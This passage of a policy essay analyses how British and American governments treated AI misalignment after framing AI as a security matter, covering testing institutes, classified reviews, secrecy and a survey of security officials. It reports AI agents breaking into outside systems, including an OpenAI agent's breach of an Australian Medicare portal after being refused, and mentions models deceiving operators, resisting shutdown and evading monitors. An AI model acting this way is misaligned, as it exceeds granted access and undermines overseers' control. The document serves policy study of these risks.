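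The essay's author replied that doubts about a pause do not make national securitization the next best choice. Technical standards, model tests, international reports and legal duties were possible within normal politics, and an emergency effort to beat China could undermine them. The author added that Republicans care about more than national security.

Later events support parts of both positions. The reader was right that Trump's return would make a pause harder to obtain, and some security specialists have since begun to address loss of control. But by January 2026 the Pentagon was describing AI as a race and putting speed ahead of caution. An official who hears only that AI is powerful may conclude that the country needs more of it, so people who raise misalignment with security officials need to ask for specific tests and limits.

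## What have governments done about misalignment since they began treating AI as a security matter?

In 2025 Britain and the United States both revised the missions of their AI testing institutes to give national security more weight. The British institute kept its research on misalignment and has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. The American government has used its power more forcefully. In June 2026 it forced two AI models out of public use and delayed the release of another, mainly because of what such models could do in a cyberattack rather than because of doubts about whether they would do what people intended.

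### Britain changed the name and kept the research

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "explore all the risks", from biased software to humanity losing control of AI completely, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the new name reflects a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

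All the dangers on that list come from people misusing AI. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which left the future of its research on misalignment unclear. He was more explicit ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) cited an international scientific report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and wrote that Britain must not ignore them. He raised these risks near the end of the letter, after weapons and crime, and presented them as future dangers.

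AISI's later work is better evidence than either statement. According to the trade association techUK (2025), alignment and control was one of three priorities in the research agenda AISI published that May. AISI then launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on misalignment. In a UK government press release, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) says that AISI studies whether models are becoming able to evade human control and how inclined they are to take misaligned actions. AISI has published a good deal of this research, including its December 2026 findings that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

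AISI's budget is not set to grow under its new name. Research plans from DSIT, the British science and technology department, allocate the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, a cut of about 9% before inflation. These figures are hard to compare with spending before the renaming. In 2023 the government promised an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute, but that was not an annual budget. The plans also don't separate spending on misalignment from spending on other work, such as fraud.

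The Alignment Project has up to £27 million to distribute, but some of that comes from AI companies. OpenAI added £5.6 million and Microsoft also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Some critics worried more about AISI's new partners. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards using advanced AI in defence. AISI's research on misalignment does not answer that concern, because a government can study misalignment and still buy unreliable military systems.

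Neither Kyle's announcement nor his letter gave AISI the power to demand access to a model or block its release. British ministers have also rarely had to choose between caution and speed, because most of the leading developers are American and AISI tests their models but does not approve them. When the government launched the Alignment Project, it presented alignment as good for growth, arguing that people will adopt AI sooner if they trust it. That may be true, but ministers who believe it have not yet had to decide what to do about a profitable model that fails a misalignment test.

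### America's small testing centre

The American institute was also called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He objected to one use of security framing but adopted another, since CAISI was to make sure that AI systems met national security standards.

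The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Nobody can demonstrate a serious loss of control until it happens, so this wording left little room for it. CAISI would also look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. Misalignment tests look for covert behaviour too, but an American model can develop it without foreign interference.

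CAISI has had little money and no stable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Since then, the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has run both organizations. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

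In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the administration's new term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

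CAISSI's one recent public product, a test called DualChem, concerns misuse. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data company Scale AI worked with the centre on 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad ends, then tested about 30 leading models on them. The models answered about half correctly, and the best about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

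Scale's head of policy said that Scale asked the government which security topic to start with, that the government chose chemistry, and that Scale could build similar tests for any other subject. The partnership dates from February 2025, so the choice may be weak evidence of official priorities after the incidents of 2026. But the government would have someone to build a similar test for loss of control if it ordered one.

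### The power to hold back a model

The National Security Agency (NSA) now runs the most important government testing of AI in the United States, because President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 put it in charge of classified hacking tests. NIST already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has only a consulting role in designing the new programme. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

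A test of hacking ability is relevant to loss of control because a model that can break into computers has more ways to escape. The test measures how much damage the model could do, but not whether it would do it without instructions. To find that out, testers would have to do as AISI does and study how the model behaves when it has a chance to deceive its operators or exceed its permissions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, which includes aligning systems with human values, to protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The order also came with no new money. The Treasury, for example, was to help form a clearinghouse for software weaknesses but had not specifically requested funds for it in the next year's budget.

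A presidential memorandum signed three days after the order comes closer to addressing misalignment. It requires AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also requires those agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The agencies can meet both requirements only if somebody checks the models before staff get them.

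The order rules out any compulsory licence for new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies could hardly refuse to volunteer after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

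The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for the limited release. The government therefore slowed its own country's companies despite talking constantly about beating China. This counts against the prediction that national security framing makes any delay unthinkable, and it supports the view that only a state can make developers wait. But the delay to OpenAI was short, and nobody had to accept the much longer wait that alignment research might need.

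Part of the new programme might unintentionally help against misalignment. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites an Axios report that models under review would stay in high-security environments, where the developer's employees would have limited access. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and a misaligned model could do harm during that time. The restriction would reduce that danger for 30 days, if the company volunteered and the reported terms are accurate.

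### Whose caution prevails?

The Defense Department has treated a supplier's caution very differently from the government's own. Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum had ruled out usage limits on lawful military work, but Anthropic wanted its contract for classified systems to keep limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. By late February the two sides were in open conflict. The administration moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of defence work, and was still fighting for it in federal courts in August. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

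The dispute is mostly about misuse, since officials would be the ones ordering mass surveillance. The limit on autonomous weapons is partly about reliability. A misaligned system does more harm when no person has to approve its actions, and the developer may know better than the buyer how often a model misbehaves.

A good argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But if the department insists on making these judgments itself, it needs people who can make them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found problems with the department's expertise in this area.

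GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examines "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The approach rests on ethical principles from 2020, one of which requires that people can switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. As of February 2026, the department reported 378 uses of AI, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. The office in charge had trouble finding enough qualified staff and coordinating with the rest of the department. GAO recommended that it set responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum where officials settle Responsible AI problems. Without these basic arrangements, a policy of testing for misalignment would be hard to carry out.

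Hegseth's hurry explains only part of this. The department's 2022 plan had already justified Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitation and speed up adoption, and the office has faced these difficulties since then. It probably didn't help that in August 2025 the department placed the office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under its research chief.

The government's judgment prevailed over the company's on both the June export controls and the Pentagon contract. The export controls made AI less available, and the contract loosened restrictions on its military use. Treating AI as a security matter therefore seems to have moved decisions about caution to officials, without settling how cautious they will be. How they treat misalignment then depends on whether anyone has given them evidence of it that they must consider.

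### Cyberattack for the agencies, alignment for the companies

Starting in the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside computer systems without permission, often during tests. Such an incident is a cyberattack, and if nobody intended it, it is also misaligned behaviour. Protecting networks deals with the attack but not the misalignment.

The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September asks them to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also asks them to make sure that their models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways". June's executive order addressed neither point. The accord followed a series of disclosures by companies that signed it, and its wording about hacking closely matches what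 they disclosed.

Besides the outside audits and board committees, each company is to have an internal team that checks whether its controls work. Robles (2026) notes in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The companies agreed to deadlines in December, after a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. They have until the end of 2026 to hire auditors, form their safety teams and publish plans for technical controls, and until the end of January 2027 to have minimum standards for those controls. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their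 work. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but a company could hire an auditor on time and give it little to examine.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, whose members include Vance and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An intelligence chief now oversees promises about alignment, which gives the subject more official standing than it had in June. The incidents brought misalignment into official language, but the government has so far left the work on it mainly to the developers, who monitor alignment and choose their own auditors. By contrast, the NSA tests hacking ability with government staff and classified methods.

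### Three bills that would change this

Congress was slow to react. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call found no consensus and reported that Trump still opposed regulation (2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

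By early December, members of Congress had put forward three more ambitious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; required levels of human oversight; liability for unintended actions |
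| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence for every advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most about misalignment. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. The government could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. A developer would be liable if its model took unintended actions that harmed someone else, which would give it a financial reason to prevent misalignment that tests had missed.

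The draft gives many of these powers to CAISSI, the centre that now has $10 million a year and no permanent director. Without a much larger budget, it could not place qualified evaluators inside even a few companies. The Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed the act in January 2027.

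These proposals would bring the government's power over AI models back into normal politics. Since June, officials have used rules that the public can't read to decide which models may go on sale. A statute, passed after open debate, would set out in advance the grounds for blocking a model. Some legislators still prefer the language of emergency. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders declared a national emergency over AI and called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. A single senator cannot invoke emergency powers this way, so his declaration was a securitizing move that needed an audience to accept it.

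### What securitization explains

The British and American governments tied their testing institutes more closely to national security within four months of each other in 2025. AISI kept alignment as a research priority, while the American centre lost directors and stopped publishing. The security framing alone cannot explain such different results. The 2024 election explains more of what happened in the United States, where Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day in office and Lutnick presented the new CAISI as a break with regulation. In Britain, AISI's remit included loss of control before the renaming, so the renaming explains little of its work on alignment. At most, the change may have made that work easier to defend by removing politically contentious subjects such as bias.

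Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes Trump's turn towards testing that year to a new class of models, starting with Anthropic's Mythos, that could find weaknesses in software with extraordinary speed. His administration had wanted to leave AI alone, but it could not ignore this ability. Security framing helps to explain why the ability moved the government when other warnings, such as researchers' observations of models deceiving their operators and resisting shutdown, had not. The NSA was already responsible for dealing with hacking, but no American agency of similar standing had the job of finding misaligned AI.

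Lobbying and rivalry with China then weakened the response. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that for several days David Sacks, Elon Musk and others seemed to have talked Trump out of the order. *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review*, from the news site Leodex, reports that Trump had delayed the order in May because he feared it would slow American companies in competing with China, and that the review stayed voluntary for the same reason. If so, the national framing gave the government a reason to test models and a reason to keep the tests voluntary. Not all industry lobbying worked against testing, however, since OpenAI asked policymakers to give the government's testing centre more money.

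The incidents and the midterm elections are the simplest explanations for the September accord and the December bills, and their effects are difficult to separate. The accord came after months of disclosures and five weeks before the election. The bills came a month after the election. AI had been a campaign issue, and Democrats were about to take control of Congress.

The FRONTIER Act's history suggests that party politics mattered. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described a single national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Democrat Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

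Securitization is most useful for explaining the means that the American government chose. Officials applied export controls to a product that Americans were already using, put an intelligence agency in charge of the decisive tests and kept the rules private. These steps would have been very hard to justify without a claim about national security. The government could use the same powers to stop the release of a model that had deceived its testers, but so far it has used them only in response to the danger of hacking.

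## What does secrecy do to work on misalignment?

Secrecy can protect a powerful model from theft and make a company more willing to tell officials about a failure. But it also reduces the number of people who can check whether a model is safe, and it hinders work on misalignment because researchers need to see where other people's methods have failed. The American government now keeps secret both its main test of AI models and the rules for using it. Companies also withhold a lot of information that no law requires them to keep secret, as Australia discovered in September 2026.

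### Which kinds of secrecy apply to AI

The strictest American secrecy rule comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under that law, information about how to design an atomic weapon or make its fuel is secret from the moment anyone works it out, even a private citizen who has never dealt with the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

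AI falls under ordinary classification rules, which apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company that finds its own model deceiving people may therefore publish the finding. If the government took over AI development, as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects, officials could classify much of the alignment research.

| Form of secrecy | How it works | Use in American AI policy |
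|---|---|---|
| Classified evaluation | Only people with official permission and a work reason see the test | The National Security Agency's test of hacking ability |
| Security clearance | The government investigates people before it shows them secrets | People who handle that test, but not AI researchers in general |
| Confidential agreement | A company and an agency promise not to disclose what they share | Government reviews of models before release |
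| Restricted weights | A developer keeps the trained model to itself | Most leading American models, usually by the company's choice |
| Born-secret rule | Information is secret whoever discovers it | None for AI, though the nuclear rule might cover a weapon design that a model produced |

The first and third of these forms rest on President Trump's executive order of June 2026. The order, as published in the Federal Register, lets officials share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Companies can submit models under nondisclosure terms, which protect company trade secrets as well as state secrets.

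Limits on who may use a model can also shut out researchers. The June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models formally barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to a letter from five senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The Commerce Department cited an undisclosed security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The department lifted the last restrictions after 18 days. A lasting order of this kind would exclude many of the people best able to study a model's misbehaviour, since AI companies hire researchers from around the world.

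### The unpublished rules of August 2026

On 4 August, White House staff met AI companies to go over the new rules for government reviews of models. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, from three unnamed sources, that only participating companies would see the rules. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) called them "secret safety measures". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that had not attended the meeting worried that they knew too little to volunteer. Officials nonetheless planned a public event to promote the framework.

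Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said that the document would keep changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. Expected changes are a weak reason for secrecy, because agencies often publish draft rules and revise them. National security may justify hiding the test itself. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

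Semafor's *Reed's view* compares the framework with drug approval and car safety testing, neither of which is secret, and suggests that the government may have little to hide yet. If that is right, secrecy mainly conceals how undeveloped the reviews are. The published order mentions only testing a model's ability to attack computers. Outsiders cannot find out whether the framework adds anything about misalignment, so they cannot tell what passing means.

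The five senators, all Democrats, had written to the administration the day before the meeting. They objected to an "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" process and asked for the standards, the legal authority behind them and a way for companies to appeal. They also asked whether independent experts could help design or run the tests. Their main argument was about competition with China. They wrote that customers who fear an American model may vanish overnight will choose a Chinese one. The letter mentions misalignment in half a sentence near the end.

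Republican Senator Ted Budd had objected to a different kind of secrecy in June. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI by May. Officials then told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the executive order took effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he pointed out that the centre's public work had shown how leading Chinese models compare with American ones. Openness therefore had supporters in both parties, but they defended it mostly as a way to stay ahead of China.

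### What secrecy protects

The strongest argument for keeping model weights secret is that a developer cannot take them back after publishing them, even if it later finds that the model is misaligned, and anyone with a copy can train away the model's safeguards. But published weights let outside researchers look inside a model to see how it reaches its answers, which they can't do through a website. A developer could meet part of that need by letting selected researchers study the weights on its computers.

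Secrecy also allows tests that nobody could run in public. To learn whether a model gives away the design of a nuclear weapon, a tester has to recognise a correct answer, and correct answers are classified. An intelligence agency can test a model against software weaknesses that the agency has not disclosed. The benefit for work on misalignment is more modest. Testers have a good reason to keep their exact scenarios private, because a published test may end up in training data, which would make it easier for a model to recognise.

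Confidentiality can also encourage people to report problems. American pilots have reported mistakes and near misses to NASA in confidence since 1976. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the reports so that other pilots can learn what went wrong. An AI company might report a model's misbehaviour more readily on similar terms, but with so few leading developers, it would be harder to hide which one had sent the report.

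### What outsiders cannot check

Rare misbehaviour is easy to miss when few people are looking for it. Suppose a model tries to deceive its operators once in every 10,000 tasks. A single team that runs 1,000 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing this. If ten teams each run 1,000 tests, the chance that at least one sees it is about 63%. Different teams would also try different kinds of test, which matters more if the behaviour appears only in unusual situations. Making an evaluation secret removes much of this advantage, because AI safety researchers are already scarce and many could not get an American clearance.

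Critics who cannot see the evidence also lose standing, as many atomic scientists did after the war. When a scientist doubts a classified result, an official can reply that she would think differently if she had read it, and she has no way to answer. The official may be right, but the public and most of Congress cannot tell.

Other governments have the same difficulty. The White House has not said whether any of them will get early access to models under the framework. If the United States announced that a new model had passed its safety tests, Britain might trust the claim, but a rival would have good reason to suspect that it was false. An agreement to hold back dangerous systems would need evidence that both sides could examine.

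Secrecy makes it easier to hide failures, including the government's own. Officials who approve a model that later escapes its developer's control would prefer to keep their test results hidden, and classification could let them do so by citing security. American rules forbid classifying information to conceal mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely prove that this was the motive.

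### A breach that Australia heard about 83 days later

A failure can stay hidden even if no government classifies it. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament.

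OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed a government address for tip-offs from the public. Cybersecurity staff saw the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it about a week later.

83 days passed between the breach and the email. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. For at least 29 days, it knew and did not tell Australia, though no secrecy law prevented it from doing so. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Because the model was internal, outside researchers had no chance to find the problem first.

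The harm was small. The portal held aggregate figures about health spending, and the government found that the agent had taken no personal information. But the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the agent's actions after the portal refused its requests "misaligned behavior" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). A government cannot know how common such behaviour is if it hears about it only when the developer chooses to mention it.

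In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists among them a possible duty to report misaligned behaviour within a fixed time, and protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. Another recommendation is to explore making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps against harm by its model. This conflicts with the reporting proposals, because a company that fears prosecution has more reason to keep quiet. A sensible law would stop prompt reports from being used against the company and punish concealment severely.

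Australia did not publish the review itself at first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His department (PM&C) has since published the full text online as *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which includes a chapter on reporting obligations.

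### How codes became safer in public

Cryptography offers a precedent for relaxing secrecy. In 1993 the American government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority decrypt them. The National Security Agency had designed the chip's cipher and kept it classified. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts examine the cipher in secret, and they reported that it was strong.

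A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, experimented with a device that used the system. He found that people could disable the part that let officials listen in and still use the cipher. The five experts' report had covered the cipher but not this part. A competent secret review can still miss a problem because its scope is too narrow.

The government tried the opposite approach in 1997, when it needed a new encryption standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also houses today's AI testing centre, invited designs from anywhere in the world and asked cryptographers to attack them in public. Three years later it chose a design by two Belgians from among the fifteen candidates. In 2003 the government approved this cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard, to protect its own classified information.

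Cryptographers can publish a cipher because its security depends on a key, a secret number that users can change. AI testers could similarly publish what counts as a failure, how many trials they ran and how often the model failed, and keep only the exact scenarios secret. The comparison has limits because, unlike a cipher, a model exposed to a description of a test method may recognise that new scenarios of the same type are tests. Testers would therefore have to change their methods from time to time as well as their scenarios.

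### What to publish and what to withhold

Secrecy does the most harm when it hides findings that other developers need to avoid the same mistake. If one company discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their reasoning, its competitors may be using that method too. They may also be relying on a safety technique that has stopped working or a type of monitor that has started to miss things. Publishing such results does little to help a rival state build a stronger model, and it makes that state less likely to lose control of the models it has. Basic facts about incidents should also be public, including what the system did, what it had permission to do and how long people took to notice.

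The case for withholding weights, weapon designs, private data and test scenarios still in use is much stronger. Software weaknesses should stay secret only until someone fixes them. OpenAI would have been wrong to publish the weakness in the Medicare portal before it was fixed, but it could have told Services Australia, the agency responsible, in August.

The hardest decision is whether to publish detailed accounts of how a model evaded its monitors. Other developers need these accounts to improve their defences, but future models might learn from them if the accounts entered the training data. Developers could share the details in confidence with each other and with government testers, including foreign ones, and publish how often the evasion worked.

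A time limit would make it harder to use any of these exceptions as an excuse. Google's Project Zero, which looks for weaknesses in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. An agency or company that withheld a misalignment finding could face a similar deadline and would have to give an independent reviewer a specific reason for any extension.

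## What do security officials and the public want when AI is framed this way?

Rules on testing and disclosure need support from officials and voters. In a 2026 survey, American security professionals typically put the chance of losing control of AI within ten years at about one in three, but they split almost evenly between favouring speed and safety. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but when a poll makes them choose, they tend to prefer strict rules to the lead. Neither finding shows that security framing changed anyone's mind. Few experiments have tested this, and in the most direct one, a message about staying ahead of China had little effect.

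### Who answered the survey

The survey was run by the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that proposed warning levels for loss of control, and supported by the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI training in 2023. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that the institute invited 350 people and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the American government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former National Security Council staff.

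The researchers found participants through professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so the sample was not random. Of the participants, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who agree to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about AI, even for $150, may well take its dangers more seriously than their colleagues do. Recruiting more people through the same networks would not remove this bias, although the foreword to the results presents the number of participants as a guard against bias.

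The sponsor's support may have influenced which questions the institute asked, but it doesn't make the answers false. The survey also closed just before the news that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, as Tkeshelashvili points out in a quote in Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Respondents therefore answered before the best-known example of a system exceeding its limits became public.

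### What they expected from AI

When respondents ranked the three greatest AI threats to American security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Only 39% included people gradually handing over control to AI systems.

Respondents still saw a substantial chance of loss of control when the survey asked about it directly. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. They split evenly, 39% to 39%, on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level abilities in every field.

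The Institute for Security and Technology's publicity made these results sound firmer than they were. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), states that 33% expected a loss of control within ten years. But 33% was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it, and an event with a 33% chance will probably not happen. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within that time.

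Respondents thought mass death much less likely than loss of control. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction below 1%. The press release describes this loss of control as irreversible. If respondents understood it that way, many must think that AI could stay outside human control without killing that many people.

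### The price of leadership

One question asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. Deciding whether to delay involves the same trade-off, so officials who disagree this much about it could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

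Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's estimate of the risk with that person's own limit. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one. The institute combined the first two groups to report that 61%, or about 34 people, saw the risk at or above what they would accept. Around 25 of them clearly thought the risk was too high. The other nine chose the same range for both answers, so their estimates could have been above or below their limits.

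The question also doesn't separate misalignment from misuse, which could cause a catastrophe of this size too and which respondents considered the greater threat. Tkeshelashvili nonetheless presented the 61% at the launch as a judgement about losing control of AI.

Respondents thought the risk too high, but there was no general demand to slow down. Asked to weigh speed against safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. They agreed more about specific limits. Almost all respondents (96%) wanted a person to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons. Only 10% would prioritize AI systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build.

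### Why safety would still come second

The institute announced the results under the title *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, even though a majority thought the risk had reached their limit. The phrase comes from one respondent's written comment about what they expected the government to do, rather than what respondents wanted. Without a clear risk assessment, and with political pressure to deregulate, the respondent thought safety would "likely continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development.

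Other written answers help explain why. Respondents knew of no process for turning a warning sign into a decision, so an analyst who found evidence that a system was escaping control might have nobody to take it to. Some thought their colleagues wrongly believed there was time to plan. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

The complaint that matters most for misalignment was that the government cannot check what AI companies tell it. Respondents said that too little is spent on testing, that there is no independent evaluation, and that there is no reliable way to measure what the most capable models can do. As a result, officials cannot confirm how a system behaves before they use it for critical military work. Respondents blamed a shortage of technical staff, which leaves officials dependent on the companies that sell the systems. Some feared that companies would use this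 dependence to shape policy for profit. Cybersecurity Dive listed the government's inability to verify companies' claims among the survey's key findings.

This assessment fits other evidence, such as the small budget of the government's AI testing centre and the Pentagon's trouble finding staff for its Responsible AI work. It also matters for Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal for a government project, because the officials in charge would still need someone to tell them whether a model was safe, and the people best able to do so would mostly come from AI companies. Several respondents preferred sharing information with companies to a new "Manhattan Project", which they expected to deepen the government's reliance on a few firms.

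Some of the pressure for speed comes from security professionals. When asked in the survey what would hold back military use of AI, respondents mentioned slow procurement in roughly a quarter of answers, and many blamed a fear of taking risks. One respondent criticised "a culture that confuses caution with control". A person can reasonably want both faster purchasing and better safety tests, but an official who removes obstacles to purchasing may also remove the tests. This is the danger in Pete Hegseth's January memorandum.

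These answers are all opinions rather than decisions. Anonymity probably made them more candid, but someone who sets a 1% limit in a survey has not had to cancel a valuable project for exceeding it.

### Voters want the lead and the rules

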